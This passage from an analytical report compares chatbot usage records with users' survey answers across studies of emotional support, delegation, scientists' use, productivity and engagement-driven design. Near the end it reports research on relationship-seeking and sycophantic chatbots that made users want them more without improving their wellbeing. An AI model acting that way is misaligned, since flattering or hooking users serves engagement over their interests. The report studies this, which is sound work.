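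| Deming | 1.9% | ChatGPT messages | Relationships and personal reflection | May 2024 to July 2025 |
| Anthropic | 2.9% | Claude conversations | Advice, coaching, counselling, companionship, romantic or sexual roleplay | April 2025 |
| Rutgers University | About 4.4% | ChatGPT conversations | Emotional support | July 2025 to June 2026 |

The difference in populations doesn't explain the gap. Pew's 20% is for the age group most likely to seek support, so it is higher than a figure for all adults would be. But its base includes young people who never use chatbots, so the share among young users must be higher still. Verasight's 42% is a share of people who use AI for their health, not of all Americans, and its small sample gives it a margin of error of 6.8 points.

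The difference in unit could explain the whole gap between Pew's figure and ChatGPT's. If 20% of ChatGPT users sought support and all users sent the same number of messages, those users would need to devote only about one message in ten to support for it to make up 1.9% of all messages. That share is quite believable, so the gap doesn't imply that anyone exaggerated.

Definitions also matter, though probably less. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to "How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship"* (2025), the company's count excluded conversations that mainly produced content, such as stories and business documents, and requests for help in comforting someone else. To check whether its categories were too narrow, Anthropic had Claude judge which of about 116,000 other conversations were emotionally significant, again leaving out content creation. The categories covered 86%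 of the emotionally significant ones, and the rest were often about medical information, dreams or poems. Including the rest would raise the 2.9% to at most about 3.4%.

Someone who asks about a frightening lab result may feel emotionally supported and say so in a survey. Anthropic's study might count her conversation only as a request for medical information. In the ChatGPT study, which gave each message a single topic, her message would probably fall under health and self-care.

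A wider definition can also make a type of use appear to have grown. A later Anthropic analysis found that around 6% of a million Claude conversations sought personal advice, according to the University of Michigan's *People are asking AI models for life advice*. That is about twice the earlier 2.9%, but the 6% includes questions about whether to take a job or how to manage money. Relationships made up 12% of the advice conversations, or about 0.7% of the total. The two analyses can't show whether people had begun to confide in Claude more often.

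Estimates of companionship use depend most on which product is studied. Companionship and roleplay together made up less than 0.5% of Claude conversations, and romantic or sexual roleplay less than 0.1%. These figures partly reflect Anthropic's training of Claude to discourage such roleplay, and Anthropic acknowledges that apps built for companionship may see very different patterns. A survey about chatbots in general would include people who use those apps.

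The press ranking has a different problem, because a use's rank depends on how finely someone divides the list. Zao-Sanders used more than 100 categories, and therapy and companionship came first with only about 4% of the data. Coding made up 8%, but he split it across several categories. Writing accounted for at least 20 of the top 100 uses. If he had merged the coding categories and separated therapy from companionship, coding would have ranked first.

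Zao-Sanders argues that his 4% is close to OpenAI's 1.9%, and Anthropic writes that its 2.9% aligns with OpenAI's research. Agreement needs the same checks as disagreement, and these figures fail them because the first comes from forum data, the second from messages and the third from conversations, and their categories differ. All three support the conclusion that emotional and personal topics take up a small share of what people do with general-purpose assistants, but they are no reason to think that the true figure is about 3%.

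A small share can still be a lot of messages. United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT* gives the volume in its title, and 1.9% of that is more than 47 million messages a day.

None of these figures shows that people misreport how often they seek support. To test that, a provider would have to count the people who had at least one conversation seeking support in a year, and ask a random sample of its users about the same year in the same terms. Anthropic didn't analyse its results by user, so it can't make this comparison from its published study. Rutgers could publish the share of its panel with at least one conversation about emotional support. That share would be much easier to compare with Pew's 20% than any figure in the table.

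### Collaboration and delegation

Professionals said their work with AI was more collaborative than it looked in Claude's records, and the same checks apply to this gap. Anthropic calls collaborative use augmentation and delegated use automation. Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) gives "let's write this report together" as an example of augmentation and "translate this into French" as an example of automation. In Anthropic's interviews, the split was 65% augmentation to 35% automation. In the records, it was 47% to 49%, with the rest unclassified.

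Anthropic listed five possible explanations, but did not mention that the interview percentages are shares of people and the usage percentages are shares of tasks. This difference could matter even if everyone describes their use accurately. In a hypothetical group of 100 professionals, 65 mainly collaborate and do so in 70% of their tasks, while the 35 who mainly delegate still collaborate in 30% of theirs. If everyone brings ten tasks, 56% of all tasks are collaborative. If those who mainly delegate bring twenty each, perhaps because handing over a task takes less time, the share falls to 49%, the same as among the tasks Anthropic could classify.

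These numbers are invented, so they show only that counting conversations rather than users could produce the whole gap. Anthropic could measure how much of the actual gap this explains by grouping its recorded conversations by account and counting how many users mainly collaborate.

The period may also explain part of the gap. The Decoder reported an augmentation share of 57% from Anthropic's first Economic Index, in early 2025. (It called the 57% a share of users and the remaining 43% a share of applications, but two parts of the same total must have the same unit.) The share had fallen to 47% by September, and Anthropic's January 2026 report put it at just over half. Because the share moved ten points in a few months, it is an unreliable basis for explaining an 18-point gap.

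Anthropic's own explanations are all plausible, and each would need different data to test it.

**The interviews and usage data may cover different people.** Only 16% of the general group in the interviews worked in computing or mathematics, while coding dominates Claude's usage data. Anthropic could ask a random sample of Claude users the interview question, or compare teachers' answers with teaching tasks and programmers' answers with coding tasks. If the gap disappeared within each occupation, the mix of occupations would explain it.

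**People may change Claude's output after the chat ends.** A user who asks for a letter and then rewrites half of it has collaborated, but her conversation looks like delegation. Anthropic could take a random sample of conversations labelled as automation and ask the users what they did with the result. With their consent, it could also compare Claude's draft with the version they used, to avoid relying on their memory.

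**People may use different assistants for different tasks.** Someone might write with Claude and translate documents with another assistant, and her answer about "AI" would cover both. The best test would use each participant's history from every assistant they use. The Rutgers panel shows that tens of thousands of people will share their history from one assistant, though collecting histories from several would be harder. A simpler test is to ask half of the participants about AI in general and the other half about Claude only. If the two groups' answers hardly differed, this explanation would look weak.

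People may misreport how they use AI because they remember it poorly or because using AI at work carries a stigma. Anthropic could ask people about the last task they did with AI as well as the main role it plays for them. It could also let a random half answer anonymously to see whether they admit to more delegation than the others. Measuring the gap between each person's answer and their actual use requires usage records and survey answers from the same people.

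**Professionals may see an exchange as more collaborative than it looks in the transcript.** Suppose Ruth pastes in her essay question, receives an essay and changes three sentences. She might say that she and the assistant wrote it together, while Claude would classify the conversation as automation. Anthropic could show people their own past conversations and ask them to label each one. If their labels differed from Claude's, they and Claude would be defining collaboration differently. If the labels matched but people still overestimated how often they collaborate, the cause would be their memory or what they were willing to say.

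In its list of limitations, Anthropic calls the difference a "gap between perception and practice". That is premature, because it treats one or two of the five explanations as established when the company had tested none of them. Grouping the records by account would be a good first step, since Anthropic already has the data.

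## Measuring behaviour and opinions in the same study

Grouping the records by account would show how many people mainly delegate, but not how they would describe their own use. A team would need a linked study to learn that, with both usage records and survey answers for the same people.

Suppose 60% of the students who use an assistant say they mainly want to learn, and 70% mostly ask it for finished work. If these figures come from separate samples, the share of students who do both, as Ruth does, could be anything from 30% to 60%. The two groups add up to 130% of students, so at least 30% must belong to both, and no more than 60% can, because only 60% said they want to learn. A linked study can count the students in both groups and show how they differ from the rest, for example whether they tend to stop using the assistant after their exams.

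Many studies combine usage records with a survey of people other than the users in those records, as Anthropic did when it compared its interviewees with Claude records. These studies aren't linked, so they can compare groups but not individuals. A study is linked if the researchers could find out how the person who gave a particular survey answer used the assistant.

### OpenAI's survey of people who talk to ChatGPT

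In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, combined survey answers with an automated analysis of the same people's conversations. They studied emotional use of ChatGPT, focusing on Advanced Voice Mode, a feature for spoken conversation. They followed "power users", who ranked among the feature's 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day, and a control group chosen at random from all its users.

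In mid-November 2024, the researchers used a pop-up to invite both groups to answer 11 multiple-choice questions, such as whether they considered ChatGPT a friend. They received 4,076 responses, 1,743 of them from power users, and stored each with the account's internal identifier. A language model then labelled voice conversations using 25 classifiers. Five covered broad themes such as loneliness, and the other 20 covered specific behaviour, such as a user seeking support or ChatGPT calling someone by a pet name. Nobody read the conversations, and the researchers kept only the labels.

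The joined analysis covered only about 400 people, far fewer than the survey. The researchers had by then narrowed their focus to power users, and they needed people who had both answered the survey and held more than 80% of their conversations in English. These people's survey answers broadly matched their usage records. Those who considered ChatGPT a friend expressed affection, sought support and attributed human qualities to it in a larger share of their conversations than the others did. This is some evidence that the classifiers detect something real, which is useful because OpenAI had checked them against only a small set of examples. But the evidence comes from unusually heavy users who chose to answer the survey.

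Power users differed more from other users in the records than in the survey. The two groups gave similar survey answers, though power users were slightly more likely to call ChatGPT a friend. In the records, all the classifiers tended to flag power users' conversations more often, and a few, including the one for pet names, flagged them more than twice as often. The survey may have missed many of the most attached users, because the pop-up appeared only on the website, while the voice feature was at first available only on mobile devices.

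Averages also hide the people a company most needs to know about. Most power users almost never triggered a given emotional classifier, but the top tenth triggered it regularly, and for a few people it flagged more than half of their conversations. A survey of several hundred ordinary users might include hardly anyone like this. Over three months, emotional cues stayed level or declined for most users but increased for a small group. The researchers couldn't tell whether ChatGPT or events in these people's lives had caused the increase.

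### The four-week trial

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail a randomised trial that the same team ran to study causes. Participants had to use ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three formats (text, a professional-sounding voice or a more expressive, engaging voice) and one of three topic conditions (personal, non-personal or free choice), which made nine groups. Questionnaires covered loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, meaning compulsive use with harmful consequences.

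Of the 2,539 people recruited, 981 completed the trial. The nine groups averaged about 109 members at the end, and none had fewer than 99, so no version of the chatbot caused far more people to leave than the others. The people who stayed may still have differed from those who left, for example by being more comfortable with daily chats.

Participants who spent more time with ChatGPT ended the trial lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. The researchers randomised the kind of chatbot and the topic but not the time spent, so this result doesn't prove that heavy use does harm. People averaged 5.3 minutes a day, barely more than the minimum, and those who went far beyond it (one averaged almost 28 minutes) did so by choice. Someone whose partner moved out in the second week might talk to ChatGPT for longer and also feel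 lonelier, and adjusting for loneliness on the first day wouldn't correct for that.

Adjusting for time spent can distort the comparison between voice and text. Among people who spent equal time with the chatbot, those with either voice were slightly less lonely and less dependent than those with text, though this advantage faded with heavy use. But voice also led people to talk for longer, at 5.6 minutes a day with the professional voice and 6.2 with the engaging one, compared with 4.4 with text. If longer use increases loneliness, adjusting for time leaves part of voice's harm out of the estimate. A company deciding whether to switch people to voice needs the total effect, including the effect of the extra minutes, so it should also compare the groups without that adjustment.

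Over the four weeks, participants on average became slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less. The study had no group without a chatbot, and Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the season might explain both changes.

The trial collected both transcripts and questionnaires, so the researchers could also test whether emotional conversations are a sign of dependence. The heaviest users reported more dependence, and their conversations triggered the emotional classifiers more often. People assigned personal topics also triggered the classifiers more often than people who chose their own topics, but they reported slightly less dependence at equal usage time. A company that measured dependence by counting emotional conversations would have ranked these two groups in the wrong order.

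In an earlier sample of 398,707 ordinary ChatGPT conversations, Phang and colleagues had found that most classifiers for emotional cues flagged voice conversations three to ten times as often as text. But in the trial, which randomly assigned people to voice or text, ChatGPT's text replies showed emotional cues more often than even the engaging voice did. The most likely explanation is that in everyday use, people who want an emotional conversation tend to choose voice. OpenAI could easily have concluded from usage records alone that voice made conversations more emotional.

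### Linked surveys of Claude users

For its June 2026 Economic Index report, Anthropic linked the survey answers of about 9,700 people to their Claude use. It sampled up to 20 sessions per person from mid-May to early June and left out anyone with fewer than five. The results suggest that inferring people's jobs from their conversations can be misleading. Managers made up 23% of respondents, but management tasks made up only 4% of Claude sessions, probably because managers mostly use Claude for other things.

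The linked data also showed that people who delegated a larger share of their sessions thought AI could do more of their work on its own. They were more optimistic about their pay and job security too. To explain the first pattern, Anthropic suggests that people may learn what AI can do by handing tasks over, or that those who already believe in its abilities may be more willing to delegate. Surveying the same people again after a few months would help to separate these explanations, especially if the company also had records of how their delegation had changed.

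Sixty-eight percent of respondents said they learned more with AI, and this share was about the same among heavy and light delegators. Anthropic concedes that these answers don't rule out a loss of skills. People may misjudge their own learning, so someone who is losing skills could still report learning a lot.

Twenty sessions give only a rough idea of how someone uses Claude. If a user delegates in half of her sessions, the share in a random 20 will typically be about 11 percentage points too high or too low, and in a random five about 22 points. The differences between respondents are not much larger than this. Anthropic reports that women's share of delegated sessions was 7.3 points, or 0.33 standard deviations, below men's, which implies a standard deviation of about 22 points. Even if everyone had 20 sessions, a true correlation of 0.40 between delegation and some opinion would appear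 as roughly 0.35. Sampling error of this kind hides relationships and rarely creates them, so finding a clear relationship is more trustworthy than finding none.

A study that links survey answers to usage data can still include comparisons that don't match people's answers with their own usage. Anthropic found that people reported AI could do a larger share of their work than it had observed people doing with Claude, and concluded that respondents "use AI for more than we give it credit for". But the survey question was about what AI could do, not what people used it for, and the observed figure was an average for each occupation, not a record of the respondent's own sessions. So the gap doesn't show that anyone uses AI more than the records indicate, or that anyone misreported their use.

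Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026) reports on another linked study, published in December. According to *Anthropic Study of 2,000 Claude Users* (Faisal, 2026), the company surveyed 2,192 people in March and 624 of them again in September, and matched their answers to their usage data. On Claude.ai, the amount of use was almost unrelated to life satisfaction and the other three measures of wellbeing. People who said they used AI deliberately scored higher on all four, with correlations from 0.17 for life satisfaction to 0.36 for self-knowledge.

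Wellbeing correlates more strongly with deliberate use than with amount of use, but some of the stronger correlation may come from the method, so these results don't establish that how people use AI matters more than how much. Deliberate use and wellbeing were measured in the same questionnaire, and a person who was cheerful that day, or who likes to present herself well, may have given high answers to both sets of questions. The amount of use came from the records, which her mood that day couldn't affect. Asking about deliberate use and wellbeing a week apart would reduce the influence of a passing mood, but not of a habit of giving flattering answers.

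These results are compatible with the trial. Fang and colleagues found that heavy users were more dependent on the chatbot, but people can be dependent and still be satisfied with their lives. In the September follow-up, the only decline was in how capable people felt, which fell by 0.09 points on a five-point scale and by 0.27 among those aged 18 to 24. Faisal reports that rising Claude use did not explain this decline. Only 28% of the original group answered both times, so it may partly reflect who came back.

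### Three studies of scientists

In autumn 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each combined usage records with a survey to study how scientists use AI. Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) covers research sessions on the company's consumer plans. OpenAI's *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analyses messages from members of a ChatGPT plan for academic researchers. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) uses interactions with Google's Gemini.

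| Study | Usage records | Survey | Connection between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 207,049 sessions | 528 scientists | Compared task by task |
| Liao and colleagues | Over 580,000 messages from 1,819 scientists | 251 scientists | Respondents from the same programme |
| Codreanu and colleagues | 15 million interactions, filtered for scientific work | Over 600 scientists | A shared list of scientific tasks |

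OpenAI came closest to a linked study, because its survey respondents belonged to the group whose messages it analysed. But each of the paper's four main findings comes from either the messages or the survey, so none depends on matching individual scientists' answers to their own use. Google's shared list of tasks makes its survey and usage categories comparable, but its interactions were anonymous, so it could compare only totals. Anthropic also compared totals.

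The figures below cover three of the tasks in Anthropic's study and come from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026). "Claude" here means the Claude chat and Cowork products.

| Task | Claude sessions | Claude Code sessions | Estimated research time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 33.7% | 48.1% | 27.6% |
| Data gathering | 11.5% | 11.9% | 28.6% |
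| Ideas and hypotheses | 4.2% | 2.1% | 7.1% |

The surveyed scientists ranked ideas and hypotheses as the most important activity for research results, followed by data gathering. Both activities' shares of use look small given that ranking, but scientists don't divide their time by importance, and they spend only about 7% of it on ideas. In Claude, the share of sessions for ideas is 59% of their share of research time. For data gathering the figure is 40%, so its use falls further short of its research time. In Claude Code, the figure is higher for data gathering than for ideas, as one would expect of a tool for writing software.

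Use followed AI's abilities more closely than it followed the scientists' ranking of tasks by importance. According to a Korean summary, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), a language model rated how capable AI is at each task. Tasks in the top fifth appeared in Claude about twice as often as their share of research time would suggest, and in Claude Code about four times as often. Tasks in the bottom fifth, which includes most physical work, hardly appeared. Because important tasks aren't necessarily hard, the scientists' ranking doesn't establish the conclusion in Business Science Daily's *AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) that scientists don't use AI most on the problems they call hardest.

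The importance ranking can't show whether scientists expect poor help with ideas or don't want any help. A scientist may want to keep ideas for herself because she considers them the most important part of her work, and Anthropic suggests that some do. It also notes that ideas may come up in sessions labelled as something else. In a separate sample from Claude Science, a product for researchers, ideas made up 8% of sessions, perhaps because the product suits work on ideas better or attracts different people.

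Other evidence on whether scientists want AI to generate ideas is mixed. Many of the 125 scientists in Anthropic's earlier interviews did, but the scientists whom Codreanu and colleagues surveyed reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, so more hypotheses might not help them much. A company could measure demand by asking scientists which tasks they want help with and why they don't use the assistant for them, then checking whether the same scientists start to when a better model comes out.

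According to 智东西's *科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026), a Chinese news report on OpenAI's study, 68% of scientists used ChatGPT to explore or refine research ideas. This is much higher than Anthropic's 4.2%, but it is a share of people, counting anyone who sent at least three such messages, while Anthropic's figure is a share of sessions. In about 36% of the messages about ideas, scientists asked ChatGPT to improve an idea they already had, and in about 23% they asked it to propose the research question. This breakdown would be more useful to a product team than the 68% figure.

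Usage records can also reveal things people might not admit in a survey. *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI* (许, 2026), an article for the Chinese site ScienceNet, reports that more than a quarter of the scientists in OpenAI's study used AI to assess manuscripts, which many journals restrict or forbid for peer reviewers. A survey would probably have produced a lower figure. But OpenAI's staff didn't read the messages, so they couldn't check by hand whether the software had misclassified some authors polishing their own drafts as reviewers.

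Most of the evidence on productivity comes from the surveys. OpenAI's respondents estimated that they worked about 1.9 times as fast with AI, and Google's reported saving nearly seven hours a week. These figures are compatible. At 1.9 times the speed, an hour of work with AI replaces 1.9 hours without it, so a scientist would save seven hours by doing just under eight hours of AI-assisted work a week. That seems realistic, since nearly half of Google's respondents used AI every day. But the agreement is only weak evidence that the figures are accurate, because both are self-reported and will be too high if scientists tend to overrate AI's help.

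Xu quotes Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville, who doubts the speed-up because people are bad at judging their own productivity and AI enthusiasts are worse. OpenAI's respondents had all signed up for free access to its models, so enthusiasts were probably common among them. About 45% also said that the time they spent checking or correcting replies limited the value of AI. In the messages, Liao and colleagues found that scientists asked for clarification, checking or revision after about a third of requests. This figure doesn't measure how much time checking takes, because ChatGPT has no record of a scientist looking up a citation in the library.

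EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026) explains that OpenAI asked respondents to imagine an important discovery that would take ten years without AI, and to estimate when it would come with AI. The 98% who expected AI to speed up discovery were therefore making a forecast. Their answers are useful as a record of what scientists hope for, but they are not evidence that research has become faster.

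Google's survey revealed a kind of use that its records of Gemini interactions couldn't show. The scientists surveyed used specialised models, such as those that predict protein structure, about as much as they used coding assistants. Someone studying only the Gemini records would underestimate how much science depends on AI.

### How accurately people recall their use

Researchers compared recalled with recorded use of other technologies long before they did so for chatbots. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of discrepancies between logged and self-reported digital media use* (Parry, Davidson and colleagues, 2021) combined 106 results from studies that had both logs and people's own estimates of their use of media such as phones and social media. The average correlation between the two was about 0.38, and the estimates were rarely accurate. Questionnaires on problematic use were even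 more weakly related to the logs, so a high score doesn't show that a person uses a technology a lot.

A correlation of 0.38 between recalled and recorded use means that recalled use accounts for only about 14% of the variation in recorded use. A company that relies on recall can therefore miss real relationships. Suppose recorded use has a correlation of 0.30 with loneliness. If people's errors have nothing to do with how lonely they are, recalled use will have a correlation with loneliness of only 0.38 × 0.30, or about 0.11. If lonely people tend to overestimate their use, the correlation will be higher, and one could appear even where recorded use and loneliness are unrelated.

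There is less evidence on how well people recall chatbot use, and the figure for phones may not apply. People often pick up a phone without thinking, but they usually start a conversation with an assistant for a purpose, so they may remember it more easily. However, someone who uses assistants in several apps may not know which ones they used or how often. OpenAI's voice survey was mainly about how people saw ChatGPT, and Anthropic's Economic Index survey about their work and expectations, so neither result is conclusive about recall. A provider that already links surveys to records could easily test this by asking people on how many of the past seven days they had used its assistant and comparing their answers with the records.

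### Believing AI saves time and measuring whether it does

Even people who remember using AI may misjudge what it did for them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial by METR in which sixteen developers worked on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well. The researchers randomly allowed or barred AI on each task. Before starting, the developers predicted that AI would cut the time their tasks took by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had cut the time by 20%, but tasks had taken 19% longer with AI.

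In METR's study, a task that would have taken developers 100 minutes without AI took them about 119 minutes with it, but they believed it had taken about 80. They thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down, and doing the work had barely changed their minds. Usage records wouldn't have exposed the mistake either, since they would have shown skilled people using the tools for real work. METR could detect it only because it had comparable tasks done without AI.

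The trial shows that an experienced user's confident estimate can be wrong by a wide margin, which is reason enough not to report "1.9 times as fast" as a measurement. But the trial was small, and the developers knew their projects so well that an assistant had less to offer them than it would a newcomer. They also used tools from early 2025, which today's coding agents have long surpassed. The result therefore doesn't show whether AI slows programmers down now, or that the scientists in the 2026 surveys were wrong about their own speed.

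*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026), METR's attempt to update the result, reported that developers from the first trial now took about 18% less time with AI and newly recruited developers about 4% less, though both estimates were consistent with no effect. METR thought the true gain was probably larger, because some developers had declined to take part rather than work without AI, and others had held back the tasks for which they most wanted it. The remaining tasks were therefore likely to be ones on which AI helped less. METR's later estimates from Anthropic's pilot can't replace such a trial, because Claude supplied the figures for how long tasks would take without AI.

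Those refusals are strong evidence of what developers want, since some of them gave up paid work to avoid coding without AI. They are much weaker evidence of how much time AI saves, because developers in the first trial had also believed it was helping them. A company could reasonably use the refusals to decide that programmers need uninterrupted access to its assistant, but it would still have to time them before claiming that the assistant makes them faster. Since so few will now agree to work without AI, the company could perhaps randomly assign them different versions of the assistant.

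## Deciding which evidence should count when they conflict

Suppose a linked study finds that thousands of students are like Ruth. They ask for finished essays, sincerely say they want to learn to write, and describe their own use accurately. Better measurement can't remove this conflict, because both results are correct. The company has to decide whether the requests, the self-reports, or something else should guide the assistant.

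### An impulsive self and a reflective self

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, built a mathematical model of this problem for social media feeds. They compare the platform to a party host deciding whether to refill a bowl of crisps that a guest has emptied. The guest may love crisps, or may hope someone will take the bowl away.

The model splits each user into an impulsive self, which reacts only to the item on the screen, and a reflective self, which thinks ahead. The reflective self decides whether to open the app. After each item, though, the impulsive self may carry on to the next before the reflective self can stop. The outcome depends on four quantities:

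- value (v), the average benefit of an item while the reflective self is still interested
- span (q), the chance after each item that the reflective self is still interested
- moreishness (p), the chance that an item draws the impulsive self straight on to the next
- the outside option (W), the benefit of spending the same time on something else

The reflective self stays interested for 1/(1 − q) items on average, and the user gains v − W from each. After that, the user keeps going until an item fails to hook the impulsive self, which takes another p/(1 − p) items on average. Each of these costs W, because the user gets nothing from it and could have been doing something else. So:

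expected items = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Suppose v is 2, W is 1 and q is 0.8, so the user wants five items and gains one unit from each. The table shows what happens as the platform makes its feed more moreish.

| Moreishness | Wanted items | Unwanted items | Total items | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
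| 0.75 | 5 | 3 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 4 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A platform that tracks only session length would see sessions grow from five items to nine and read this as steady progress, while the benefit to the user fell by four-fifths. In the last row, a visit would bring nine unwanted items and a net loss of 4, so the reflective self never opens the app. This would explain why some very heavy users suddenly delete their accounts. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the feed people use most gives them no net benefit.

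Longer sessions can also mean that users benefit more. If the platform had raised the span to 0.875 and kept moreishness at zero, users would again have consumed eight items, but with a benefit of 8 instead of 2. The platform can't distinguish these cases by session length, so it can mistake one for the other even though its only goal in the model is to make users happy.

People can use a platform more and benefit less even when they aren't impulsive. Suppose a platform replaces short tutorials with long-winded ones, so that value falls to 1.2 and span rises to 0.9. With no moreishness, people watch ten items instead of five and gain 2 instead of 5, because it takes them longer to learn what they came for. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the most-used version isn't the most beneficial one, it is either more moreish or holds people's interest for longer while giving them less per item.

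Asking users can help separate these cases. If people say they wanted five items and the records show eight, the three extra items imply a moreishness of 0.75, which we couldn't work out from either source alone. But the platform shouldn't simply minimise unwanted use, because that would also fall to zero if everybody left.

### From feeds to assistants

Assistant providers, like feed providers, have a record of use but not of benefit. The tutorial example applies best to assistants, because conversations also get longer when an assistant only partly answers a question.

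Conversations that resemble a relationship seem most likely to make people want to keep going. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined chats from people, some of whom had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with chatbots within months. After either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long. This is only a correlation, and people who are already attached may both say so and stay longer.

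A randomised trial by Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, gives better evidence. They altered the internal activations of an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, to make it seek a relationship with the user more or less strongly. They then randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to use different versions for five to ten minutes each weekday over four weeks. In the first session, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging, on a 100-point scale, than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points, and overall participants found the two kinds about equally helpful.

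Yet people who talked to the relationship-seeking versions were about 6 points sadder when conversations ended and about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Their emotional and social health was no better. Across all versions, 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. The researchers measured wanting by how sad people were when conversations ended. That sadness rose mainly in the final week, so some of it may have been ordinary reluctance to say goodbye.

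OpenAI tracks whether people return. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the reflective self decides whether to open the app, so return visits are better evidence of benefit than time spent. But the trial suggests that people's wish to return can grow without any benefit to their wellbeing.

The analogy is also weaker because a feed supplies the next item without being asked, while an assistant usually waits for the user to write something. When Kleinberg and colleagues extended their model to sites where users pick each item, they assumed that having to choose interrupts the impulsive self. Conversations should therefore leave less room for mindless use than autoplay does, unless every reply ends with a tempting offer to continue.

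In the model, long sessions are usually the warning sign, but Ruth's impulsive choice is the short one. She pastes in the question, takes the essay and leaves, while a lesson might last an hour. A company that relied on that sign would steer her towards the essay, which she later regrets choosing. She also loses a skill she needs in June, whereas an unwanted item in the model only wastes time.

### What Twitter showed people and what they asked for

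In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) measured the gap between Twitter users' engagement and their stated wishes. In February 2023 they recruited 806 users and collected, for each, the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown them and the ten most recent tweets from accounts they followed. The algorithm ranked tweets by predicted engagement, such as replying, retweeting or lingering. Participants read both sets in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

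The differences below are in standard deviations, a measure of how much tweets in the chronological set varied among themselves.

| Outcome | Algorithm compared with chronological order |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
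| Reader wants such tweets, politics only | −0.18 |

Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site. People's behaviour therefore conflicted with their stated wishes on political tweets but narrowly agreed with them across the whole feed, so the study doesn't show that engagement ranking generally gives people what they say they don't want.

The researchers then simulated a feed based on stated preferences. They scored each person's roughly twenty tweets as 1 for wanted, 0 for indifferent and −1 for unwanted, and kept the top ten. These tweets were happier, less angry, less partisan and less hostile than those in the algorithm's feed. But almost all the drop in partisanship and hostility came from removing tweets by the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in the algorithm's feed.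 Ranking by stated preferences could therefore show people even less from those they disagree with.

In a variation, when users wanted two tweets equally, the researchers ranked the less hostile one higher. This greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more from their own side. It also relied on a judgement about what makes a good feed that didn't come from the users' answers.

Nobody used the simulated feeds, and the researchers had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, half of them picked for engagement. A larger pool might have contained civil tweets from the other side that people would have welcomed. Participants also gave quick verdicts on single tweets, which are quite different from considered preferences.

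A newer study suggests that the kind of behaviour matters too. In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared the values that 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) said they held with the values expressed in their feeds. Posts from accounts they followed tended to match their values, with an average correlation of 0.30. But among those posts, the algorithm tended to promote the ones that matched less well, with a correlation of −0.15.

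Likes and reposts matched people's values fairly well, but replies hardly did, probably because people often reply to argue. According to code that Twitter published in 2023, its algorithm could give a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues suspect that this weighting helps explain the mismatch, but they haven't tested the cause, and they had only 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people to analyse.

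Different kinds of behaviour, such as following, liking and replying, support different conclusions about what the same person wants. A company can therefore keep using behavioural data but give more weight to deliberate acts. With an AI assistant, writing standing instructions or switching on a study mode is probably better evidence of someone's goals than sending another message late at night.

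### Choices, reflection or norms

Many economists would go by what people choose. As Milli and colleagues explain, statements may fail to predict behaviour, and people may say what they think a researcher hopes to hear. Telling a survey that she wants to learn takes Ruth no effort, but learning would take up her Sunday evening. Her choice also reflects things the company doesn't know, such as her night shifts. If the company overrides it, staff who have never met her are deciding how an adult should spend her time.

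However, the product may have shaped the choice. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger, then randomly assigned them to one or the other. After talking for five minutes, 70.1% of those assigned to the AI chose an AI for next time, compared with 45.5% of those assigned to a human. The effect held even among people who had first asked for a human. A company could therefore create a preference for its assistant by making it the easiest option, and then report that preference.

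Someone who trusts choices can reply that participants were simply learning. They found the AI more supportive than they had expected, so their second choice was better informed than their first. On this view, the remedy for a badly informed choice is to let people try the alternatives. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) had 500 people talk briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI. The sycophantic one received 54.6% of the choices. Those who picked it tended to say that it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, but were no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

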